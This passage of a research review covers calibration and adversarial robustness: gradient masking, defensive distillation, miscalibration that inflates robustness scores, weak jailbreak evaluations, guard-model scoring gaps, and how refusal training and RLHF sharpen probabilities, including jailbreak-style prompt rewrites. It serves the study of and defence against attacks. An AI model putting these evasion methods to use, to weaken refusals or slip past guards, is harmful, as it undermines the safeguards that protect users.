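Another way to study the connection is to compare images within a single classifier. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured the smallest alteration needed to change the classifier's prediction on each test image. They sorted the images by the size of this alteration, divided them into ten equal groups, and calculated accuracy, confidence and ECE on the unaltered images in each group. They did this for one ordinary network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

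Accuracy and confidence were both lowest in the most easily attacked group and rose as images became harder to attack. Confidence was higher than accuracy throughout, but the gap was generally largest for easily attacked images and almost zero for the hardest ones to attack. The general trend held on ImageNet, except that the most easily attacked tenth of images was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting, though they didn't test this.

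The pattern also appeared when they trained the same network five times from different starting points. The predicted probabilities varied much more between runs for easily attacked images. These images lie near a decision boundary, so a small change in either the weights or the image can change which side they fall on.

Qin and colleagues used the pattern to improve calibration. Their method builds on label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain labels. With ten categories and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target for the true label is 0.91 and the target for each other label is 0.01. Ordinary label smoothing applies the same strength to every image. Qin and colleagues give each of the ten groups its own strength and adjust it after every pass through the training data:

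new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The target is the probability that the network should assign to the true label, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The method measures confidence and accuracy on a group of validation images (held out of training) that are about as easy to attack as the training images being labeled. If the network is overconfident on that group, the target falls and the labels become more uncertain.

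The ECEs on clean test images were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Smoothing adapted to vulnerability | 0.64% | 2.27% |

The adapted method did particularly well on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it reduced the ECE from 16.7% to 6.4%. Applying the same adaptive rule to all images as a single group reduced it only to 9.6%, so sorting images by vulnerability contributed to the improvement.

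Vulnerability is therefore useful information for improving calibration, but this doesn't mean that better calibration makes a classifier less vulnerable. An image's position near a boundary could cause both the overconfidence and the vulnerability. Temperature scaling cut the ECE on CIFAR-10 by two thirds in the table, but the same alterations still change the prediction, even if they are harder to find with a gradient-based attack.

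Label smoothing changes a network's weights, so it could move the decision boundaries and make the network more or less robust. Measuring this effect would require attacking the networks again after training. The main comparisons by Qin and colleagues cover calibration, stability, and accuracy on clean and corrupted images, but not accuracy under attack after label smoothing. Their experiment shows that information about robustness can improve calibration, but not whether this improvement makes the network harder to attack.

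### Lowering confidence on attacked images

Stutz and colleagues designed a defense that uses confidence directly. Standard adversarial training rewards high confidence in the true label on all altered images within the training limit ε, but it doesn't constrain confidence on images with larger changes. Stutz and colleagues argue that high confidence can't sensibly extend to all images beyond the limit, which would explain why adversarial examples often lie just outside it.

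In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the network learns to become uncertain as an image moves away from the original. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. The other half consists of altered images, chosen because the network gives some wrong label a high probability. The target for these images mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over all K labels:

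target = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × uniform

λ = (1 − size of alteration / ε)^ρ

The exponent ρ controls how quickly confidence should fall as the alteration grows. With ρ = 10, the value Stutz and colleagues illustrate, an alteration of one tenth of the limit gives λ = 0.35, so with ten labels the target for the true label is 41%. Halfway to the limit, the target is about 10% for every label. The model isn't trained on alterations beyond the limit, but it is supposed to keep giving every label equal confidence there.

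In use, the classifier rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepts at least 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. They then tested it with attacks adapted to the defense, which searched for high-confidence errors. For each type of alteration, they used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps each, and counted the worst result on every image. CCAT's training used only small changes spread over all pixels, but CCAT was also more robust than standard adversarial training against larger changes and against attacks that concentrate the change in fewer pixels. It also lost less accuracy on clean images.

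Despite its name, CCAT doesn't generally reduce the ECE. In tests by Qin and colleagues, its ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.11% with ordinary training. The two-image case shows how this can happen. If the target for every attacked image is uniform, the best fit gives A the right label with 80% confidence and B the right label with 70% confidence. Both predictions are correct, so the classifier is underconfident by 24 percentage points on average. Standard adversarial training has an ECE of zero in the same case but mislabels B.

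The defense depends on discrimination, as do systems that withhold a language model's most uncertain responses. It works as long as the classifier is less confident about attacked images than about clean ones.

### Training against underconfidence

Methods such as CCAT make a classifier less confident near its training images, which can make it easier for an attacker to cause needless rejections. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) looked for altered images that a classifier still labels correctly but with very low confidence. In one example, a network was 40.1% confident that a photograph showed a Samoyed dog. After a slight alteration, it gave the same answer with 2.3% confidence. When given a standard adversarial example made from the same photograph, it gave a wrong answer with 76% confidence.

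Their search balances the true label against a uniform distribution. With the settings they used on CIFAR-10, the ideal result gives the true label a probability of 25% and each of the nine others about 8%, so the prediction is still correct but has low confidence. In inverse adversarial training, the network learns from such images with their true labels and becomes more confident on them. Cheng and colleagues also combined this with standard adversarial training, so the network learned from both wrong predictions and underconfident correct ones.

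On CIFAR-10, the combined method was about as robust to PGD as standard adversarial training, and its confidence stayed high under attacks designed to lower it. CCAT did worse against these attacks. Inverse adversarial training alone gave some protection against PGD, although the network had never trained on a misclassified example. Cheng and colleagues also found that images made to lower one network's confidence had little effect on two others, so an attacker would probably need access to the target network.

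These results are preliminary. The preprint is unfinished, and two tables meant to compare the methods on CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet contain no numbers. The main evidence is a set of curves for one network on CIFAR-10.

The calibration score is also a weaker measure than the ECE. It adds up the signed differences between confidence and accuracy over all bins, so overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in another. The sum equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, which can be zero even for a badly calibrated classifier. The written formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, but the reported values only make sense if accuracy is subtracted from confidence, so that positive scores mean overconfidence.

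CCAT had the best score under PGD, close to zero. Cheng and colleagues point out that it achieved this by minimizing confidence regardless of accuracy. A classifier that gets nearly every attacked image wrong can look well calibrated if its confidence is also close to zero.

### What adversarial training trades away

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares a wide range of adversarial training methods using the same architectures, data augmentation and attacks. It treats each model as a system that can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty worse at ranking wrong predictions above right ones. A system that relies on declining to answer can then let more errors through, even though its classifier is harder to fool.

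For example, suppose classifier A labels 50 of 100 attacked images correctly and is less confident in every wrong prediction than in any right one. Classifier B labels 55 correctly, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. If each classifier rejects the 50 images it is least confident about, A makes no errors on the rest. B makes about 22, although its robust accuracy is higher.

Sournac and colleagues propose a training method intended to improve both properties. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three labels and evidence of 8, 1 and 0, the values become 9, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%. With no evidence for any label, each has a probability of one third. Training penalizes the largest change that an attack can cause in the logarithms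 of the values after 1 is added. If none of the logarithms changes by more than 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of about 1.22.

On CIFAR-10, the method achieved a better combination of accuracy and error ranking, averaged over clean and attacked images, than the earlier methods it was compared with. Some of the conflict between robustness and useful uncertainty therefore comes from the training objective and is not inevitable. Because the result concerns error ranking, it does not show that the method improves calibration.

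If an adversarially trained classifier is miscalibrated on clean images, a developer can usually correct most of the calibration error with temperature scaling. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on those images, by 8 percentage points in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, and this loss is harder to undo.

A single temperature also can't correct underconfidence on clean images and overconfidence on attacked images at the same time. Suppose a robust classifier is 85% accurate on clean images with 75% confidence, and 55% accurate on attacked images with 65% confidence. Sharpening the probabilities reduces the underconfidence on clean images but worsens the overconfidence on attacked ones, and flattening them does the reverse. If half of the images are attacked, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the classifier may appear to need no correction. The best temperature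 depends on the share of attacked images, which the attacker controls.

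## When poor calibration only looks like robustness

Researchers can't test every change an attacker might make, so they estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This estimate can be too high because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. Most attacks try small changes and use the model's probabilities to judge which ones help. If the probabilities hardly move, the attack can't tell which changes help, and a vulnerable model looks robust.

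### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the right label a logit 4 higher than the other label's, so its confidence is 98.2%. A small change to the input reduces the lead to 3 and the confidence to 95.3%. An attacker who sees this drop knows that the change helped.

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.01 raises the leads to 400 and 300, and both probabilities then differ from 1 by less than 10^−130. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores both as exactly 1. The alteration still closes a quarter of the gap to the wrong label, but the attacker sees no change in the probability. Gradient-based attacks also fail, because the slope of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the right label, so the computer rounds the slope to zero.

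Extreme underconfidence has a similar effect. At a temperature of 1,000,000, the two probabilities are 0.500001 and 0.50000075, only about four rounding steps apart. An alteration with a tenth of the effect would usually leave the stored probability unchanged.

Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies the term to any defense that leaves an attacker without useful gradients, and lists causes other than miscalibration, such as random changes to the input.

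### Defensive distillation

Gradient masking first misled researchers in image classification. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training a network at a high temperature and using its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. The second network also trains at the high temperature but runs at a temperature of 1. This method, called defensive distillation, cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to gradients smaller by a factor of 10^30.

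*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why the gradients were so small. If training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At a temperature of 1, the logits are no longer divided, so the network becomes extremely confident. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

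The original attack succeeded on 0.45% of images. When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again during the search and made two smaller changes, it succeeded on 96.4%. A later paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports a stronger attack that succeeded every time. Across networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, it found a correlation of −0.05 between the temperature and the size of the alteration needed to fool the network, so a higher temperature made the old attacks fail without making the network harder to fool.

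Masking a signal only hinders attacks that depend on it. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation made text classifiers only slightly more robust, possibly because the attack used in the study did not need exact gradients.

### Text classifiers that seemed three times as robust

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether miscalibration alone can make a text classifier look robust. The study ran four standard attacks on DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, three models that read a whole text and assign it a label. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS change words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

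In the simplest experiment, they trained DeBERTa to sort film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset into positive and negative. After training, they made the model extremely overconfident by lowering its temperature. They also tested a form of adversarial training called Danskin's descent direction (DDi), which combines several adversarial examples in each training step. The table gives the share of reviews classified correctly.

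| Model | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Baseline made overconfident | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, recalibrated by the tester | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi training | 87.9% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, recalibrated by the tester | 87.9% | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

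The overconfident model is no more robust than the baseline. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, so any altered review that fools one model also fools the other. Under the changes TextFooler allows, the true robust accuracy of both is at most 17.8%. The overconfident model scored 54.4% only because TextFooler missed many adversarial examples.

To recalibrate a model, the tester fits a temperature to labeled, unaltered texts. The tester then runs the attack on the rescaled copy and gives the resulting texts to the original model. This last step matters for DDi, whose labels differ from the baseline's. The texts fool the original DDi model too, so its drop from 56.5% to 18.4% also applies to the model as its developer would release it.

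The illusion of robustness also appeared with the other two models and on two other datasets. On AGNews, a collection of news articles in four categories, overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 31.6% to 84.8%, and underconfidence raised it to 59.2%. On Rotten Tomatoes, underconfidence had little effect under TextFooler, raising accuracy only to 21.0%.

Raina and colleagues also examined how overconfidence disrupts the search. TextFooler and PWWS first rank a text's words by their influence on the output. The rank correlation between the baseline and its overconfident copy was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. With two labels and exact arithmetic, lowering the temperature can't change which of two altered texts has the lower confidence, so much of this mismatch probably comes from rounding.

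### Overconfidence that nobody intended

The DDi model became overconfident by accident. Its training method rescales every update to the same length, a step called gradient normalization. When Raina and colleagues removed this step, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 96.98%. Adding gradient normalization to ordinary training raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, but recalibration lowered it to 18.8%. A likely explanation is that normalization gives full weight to examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently, so training keeps raising its confidence on them.

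DDi can produce some real robustness. For a version that searched longer for adversarial examples during training, recalibration lowered accuracy under the PWWS attack from 55.5% to 31.1%, still above the baseline's 20.4%.

Ordinary overconfidence did not make the baseline look more robust than it was. Its average confidence was 97.1% and its accuracy was 89.0%, but recalibrating it left its accuracy under the TextFooler attack at 17.8%. Recalibration also barely changed the results of four standard adversarial training methods when they did not use gradient normalization.

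The overconfident copy had a gap of 11 points, only 3 more than the baseline. A calibration score would therefore be a poor warning sign, because it barely reflects the important difference between a confidence of 97%, which can still change, and one that the computer rounds to 100%. The paper's own expected calibration errors (ECEs) don't help here. It reports 48.8% for the baseline, but a model with the baseline's accuracy and average confidence can't have an ECE above about 14%.

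### Choosing the scale for a test

Fitting a temperature to ordinary data doesn't always expose the illusion. It failed on the underconfident DeBERTa model, whose average confidence stayed within 0.001 percentage points of 50%. Raina and colleagues therefore also searched for the temperature at which an attack on validation texts worked best. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%, but the search is slower because each temperature requires a new attack.

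Adversarial examples borrowed from another model were much less effective. Texts that TextFooler had found by attacking the baseline left the DDi model with 52.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% when TextFooler attacked a recalibrated copy of the DDi model.

Rescaling in the wrong direction can also weaken a test. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, examined an image classifier trained with extra weight on easily attacked images. Multiplying its logits by 10 during the search reduced its accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 43.9%. For a classifier with standard adversarial training, the same multiplication raised accuracy under attack from the published 46.7% to 52.6%. A tester should therefore try several scales and report the lowest accuracy.

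Image researchers have a way to avoid this choice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) replaced the cross-entropy loss with a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a developer can't hide adversarial examples by changing the scale. They combined an attack using this loss with three others, one of which still uses cross-entropy, and tested more than 50 published models. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but one, though the scale of the logits was not the only reason. The ratio uses the third-largest logit, so it doesn't work for a classifier with two labels.

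### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also tried to use temperature to make models genuinely more robust. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, ran it at 1, and recalibrated it before testing. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained the same way at a temperature of 1. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. Without recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler would have been 56.6%, so about four fifths of the apparent gain came from poor calibration.

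The benefit varied between datasets. The table compares accuracy under TextFooler at a training temperature of 1 with the best accuracy at any higher temperature tried, always after recalibration.

| Dataset and task | Temperature 1 | Best higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | 18.8% | 26.8% (at 200) |
| CoLA, grammatical correctness | 5.4% | 9.2% (at 10) |
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question | 20.7% | 23.5% (at 50) |
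| MRPC, whether two sentences match in meaning | 38.8% | 43.9% (at 10) |
| Emotion, feelings in tweets | 6.5% | 11.8% (at 200) |
| AGNews, news topics | 29.5% | 29.1% (at 1.5) |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because each is the best result from two to six temperatures, and results varied considerably between training runs. The gain on tweets came with a 7-percentage-point drop in ordinary accuracy. On AGNews, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 23.5%, although high temperatures helped when the model was trained on about a tenth of the data. Raina and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

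They suggest that high-temperature training works by pushing the logits further apart, so that an attacker has to change them more. This can't be the whole explanation, because if all logits are 100 times larger, the same change of wording also moves them 100 times as far. Distilled image networks had much larger logits too, and Carlini and Wagner found them no more secure than ordinary ones. The gains on text may come from another effect of the temperature on training, such as less overfitting.

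Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, report much larger gains for image classifiers, but they did not recalibrate the networks before testing. A network trained on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 100 was 94.3% accurate under an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), almost as accurate as on unaltered images, but only 37.3% accurate under Carlini and Wagner's attack. A network trained at a temperature of 1 scored 0% and 19.2%, respectively. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not robust to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. The result under PGD is therefore mostly a failure of that attack, and recalibration would help show how much of the smaller gain under Carlini and Wagner's attack is real.

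### Comparing a model before and after calibration

Suppose a developer measures the overconfident DeBERTa model's accuracy under TextFooler at 54.4%, then calibrates the model and measures 17.8%. Calibration has improved the test without changing the model's weaknesses, even though the drop makes the model look far easier to attack. The altered reviews that fool the calibrated version also fool the original, which the developer could confirm by running them through it.

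Calibration can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Some adversarially trained classifiers are underconfident, so calibrating them sharpens their probabilities. In tests by Hitaj and colleagues, sharpening made a standard adversarially trained classifier look about 6 percentage points more robust.

A fair comparison uses the lowest accuracy the tester can find at any scale, both before and after calibration. If calibration only changed the temperature, the two results should match. A difference would be meaningful only if the developer had changed the model's weights.

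Masking can still slow down a real attacker. The tester in these experiments could read the model's logits and recalibrate them, whereas an outsider who sees only a label, or a probability rounded to 100%, can't. The adversarial examples still exist, however, and someone may find them another way.

### Whether the illusion extends to jailbreaks

Raina and colleagues did not test generative language models, and none of the other experiments described here recalibrated a chat model before trying to jailbreak it. The closest evidence comes from *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which found that a large open model nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95 out of 100 when asked to rate its confidence about an image. These ratings were too coarse to guide an attack, but the model's comparisons between inputs were better calibrated and informative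 enough to guide one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they are better calibrated. Their image tests support this for the Qwen family, where the attack's success rate rose from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. But the attack succeeded less often on GPT-5 mini (35.1%) than on the older GPT-4o mini (50.8%). Even in the Qwen family, better calibration may only have made existing weaknesses easier to find.

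Weak tests are common in research on jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the attacks were adapted to each defense, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defenses. Nasr et al. do not attribute the earlier results to miscalibration.

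Masking is probably less of a problem in tests of chat models. A person who writes jailbreak prompts by hand needs to see only the model's replies, so extreme token probabilities don't hinder the attack. Automated searches often aim for a particular kind of reply, which makes them more like the targeted attacks that defeated the high-temperature image networks.

Guard models are closer to the classifiers in these experiments, since many choose between two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". If a guard's scores are nearly all 0 or 1 after rounding, an automated test that relies on those scores could miss harmful prompts that the guard would let through.

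## How training models to refuse affects their calibration

Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests during post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. The same stage often makes models overconfident. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to refuse and also concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. Restoring the model's calibration may therefore move it back towards the earlier state in which it did not refuse, so calibration and safety could conflict.

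Post-training often worsens calibration. Developers can restore calibration without undoing the post-training, but researchers who have done this have rarely checked whether refusals changed.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. It used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters as the measure of confidence. GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly less calibrated afterwards.

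Post-training also taught GPT-4 to refuse. It included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI added rewards for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. The finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But OpenAI compared calibration only before and after the whole of post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether refusal training or something else reduced calibration.

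Newer studies also find overconfidence after post-training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured expected calibration errors of 14.2% to 20.1% in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences. They chose these models for their poor calibration and passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent, so their figures don't show how common the problem is.

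Stated confidence may rise because reward models favor it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random high or low confidence scores to identical responses. One reward model gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version for 97% of the responses that people had preferred and 87% of those they had rejected.

Leng and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. They tested two models with two prompting styles on six datasets, and ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in the other 13. In some cases, ECE fell even though confidence rose. When Llama 3 8B solved school math problems step by step, RLHF lowered its ECE from 43.7% to 25.7% and raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which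 rose from 98.5% to 99.6%.

Overconfidence also develops without refusal training. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, learn partly from verifiable rewards, such as a point for each correct solution to a math problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models too confident in wrong answers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reasoning often increases the rate of false statements and makes models worse at abstaining. Rewarding correct solutions doesn't teach a model to refuse, so safety training is not the only cause of overconfidence.

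*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists other causes of poor calibration. Chat models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user, and they may adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Developers could address these causes without changing how the model handles harmful requests.

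### How a strong reward sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning for language models usually has two goals: to earn a high reward and to stay close to a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Training tries to maximize

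average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL parameter β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best possible solution has a known form:

π_β(t | x) = π_ref(t | x) × exp(R(x, t) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_β(t | x) is the probability that the trained model gives response t to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model's probability, R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio between two responses a and b doesn't depend on Z:

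π_β(a | x) / π_β(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] × exp((R(x, a) − R(x, b)) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the original ratio by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. A small β magnifies that difference, so a response with only a slightly higher reward can end up with nearly all the probability.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A to a factual question a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. It is well calibrated, so A is right in 60% of such cases. The reward model always scores A one point higher because it sounds more convincing. Now take a harmful request that the reference model refuses only 10% of the time, and suppose a refusal earns two points more than compliance. The formula gives these probabilities:

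| β | Answer A to the factual question | Refusal of the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.4% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, the model is almost certain of an answer that is right only 60% of the time. If the reward had always favored the correct answer, accuracy would have risen along with confidence. A small β causes overconfidence when the reward strongly favors one answer but does not reliably favor the correct one.

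GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to explain why trained models give less varied responses. They write that at a β of 0.001, the best solution effectively contains a single response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

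Xiao and colleagues describe a similar effect in training on pairs of responses. If 70% of people prefer one response, a trained model may favor it far more than 70% of the time. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

### Whether less sharpening means fewer refusals

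In the example, raising β from 0.2 to 1 lowers confidence in A from 99.6% to 80.3%, closer to the correct 60%. It also cuts the probability of refusal from over 99.9% to 45.1%. If developers restored calibration by increasing β for every prompt, they could make the model much less safe.

But the formula applies to each prompt separately. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. If training rewarded refusals of harmful requests but gave A and B the same reward, A would stay at 60% for any β. The model could then refuse almost every harmful request and remain calibrated on facts. In a real model, both behaviors depend on the same weights, so training on one kind of prompt can affect behavior on the other. The formula doesn't predict how.

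Temperature scaling flattens the probabilities, whereas raising β pulls them towards those of the reference model. At β = 0.2, a temperature of about 13.3 would bring A back to 60%. If the developer also used that temperature to sample responses, and not just to report confidence, the model would refuse the harmful request 64% of the time. That is a large drop, but refusal would still be more likely than compliance, whereas the reference model refuses only 10% of the time.

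### Rewritten prompts and reasoning models

*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) comes closest to testing whether calibration improves when a model moves back towards its earlier state. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues took prompt-rewriting methods from jailbreak research and applied them only to harmless questions. They reasoned that prompts designed to counteract post-training might also restore the variety in answers that post-training suppresses.

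They define a relaxation operator as a rewrite that makes a model respond as if it had trained with a larger β. Their main theorem says that such a rewrite improves calibration under these assumptions:

- The model is the best solution given by the formula above, with β small compared with the differences in reward.
- The model is overconfident at every level of confidence.
- The rewrite acts exactly like an increase in β, and the increase is small enough that the most likely answer stays the same and the model stays overconfident.

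The theorem then gives a limit on the ECE:

ECE(with rewrite) ≤ ECE(without rewrite) + O(√(log|Y| / K))

Here |Y| is the number of possible answers and K is the number of responses sampled per question. The last term accounts for sampling error, up to a constant factor. As K grows without limit, this term goes to zero and the ECE is strictly lower with the rewrite.

Because the model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The probability of the most likely answer y* changes with β at the rate

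dπ_β(y* | x) / dβ = (π_β(y* | x) / β²) × (average reward − average reward of responses that give y*)

When β is small, the most likely answer is the one whose reasoning has the highest reward, so responses that give it have above-average reward. Confidence therefore falls as β rises. The most likely answer doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same and the ECE falls too.

Very little in the proof is specific to reinforcement learning. Any change that slightly lowers an overconfident model's confidence without changing its answers would reduce the ECE. The theorem also guarantees little for the 10 samples per question that Biéchy and colleagues used. With four possible answers, √(log 4 / 10) is 0.37, while the largest average reduction they measured was about 0.07.

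They tested four reasoning models on three datasets: Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Two of the datasets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, contain difficult academic questions. In the third, the model has to infer an author's gender from invented Reddit posts. They measured confidence as the share of the 10 responses that gave the most common answer. The baseline was asking the unaltered question 10 times.

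The most effective rewrite lowered the ECE by an average of 15.8% relative to the baseline, and the reduction was statistically significant in 6 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. The second most effective lowered it by an average of 13.8%, with significant reductions in 7 pairs. A simpler rewrite lowered the ECE by only 2.9%. No rewrite significantly reduced accuracy.

The benefit varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, one rewrite reduced DeepSeek's ECE from 0.80 to 0.57, which still left it severely overconfident. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only significant reduction was on the Reddit posts, where ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

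Biéchy and colleagues couldn't directly observe whether the rewrites acted like a larger β, so they looked for two expected side effects. The entropy of the answers rose by an average of 12% to 65%, depending on the rewrite. Reasoning also became more varied in the three models whose reasoning they could read. They call this "converging indirect evidence" and acknowledge that it does not establish the mechanism.

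A rewrite that merely makes a question harder to understand could also raise entropy and lower the ECE, without any return to the reference model. When DeepSeek answered ordinary rephrasings of the SuperGPQA questions, entropy rose to 2.6 times its original level and the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.28. But accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, and Biéchy and colleagues suspect that rephrasing had changed or obscured the questions.

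Confusion is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. On school math problems that the models nearly always solved, the jailbreak-derived rewrites did not significantly harm accuracy or calibration, whereas random noise did.

Biéchy and colleagues didn't measure refusals. They suggest that two of the models benefited less because they resist jailbreaks better, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't test whether the rewrites that improved calibration most would weaken refusals most. Their method changes the prompt, not the model's weights, so an operator could use it for factual questions without changing how the model responds to anything else.

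### Matching earlier text and being right about facts

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) models the effect of safety training as miscalibration relative to the model's probabilities before that training. The paper calls this "a modeling choice rather than a claim" about what safety training is.

Initial training teaches a model to predict text, which is different from being right about facts. If 70% of the texts on a subject repeat a popular misconception, a model that predicts text perfectly gives the misconception a probability of 70%. It is well calibrated about what people write, but if this happens across many subjects, it is badly overconfident about facts.

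The text that follows an exam question is usually the correct answer, which may help explain why GPT-4 was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training. The likely next text and the correct answer differ on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell facts from tempting falsehoods. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before post-training and improved greatly afterwards, so moving away from the earlier distribution made it more accurate there.

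A harmful request usually has no factually correct response against which to measure calibration. Before safety training, a model's probability of complying reflects how such a text might continue, not whether complying is right. A model trained to refuse these requests 99.9% of the time no longer matches that earlier distribution, but its confidence in medical facts can still be accurate. Restoring the earlier distribution would by definition undo the refusals, but correcting the model's confidence in medical facts would not require changing how often it refuses.

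### Training methods that restore calibration

Several training methods improve calibration without returning a model to its earlier state. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence in good responses and low stated confidence in bad ones. Their other main method leaves the reward model alone but adjusts the reward whenever a prompt asks for a confidence score:

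new reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

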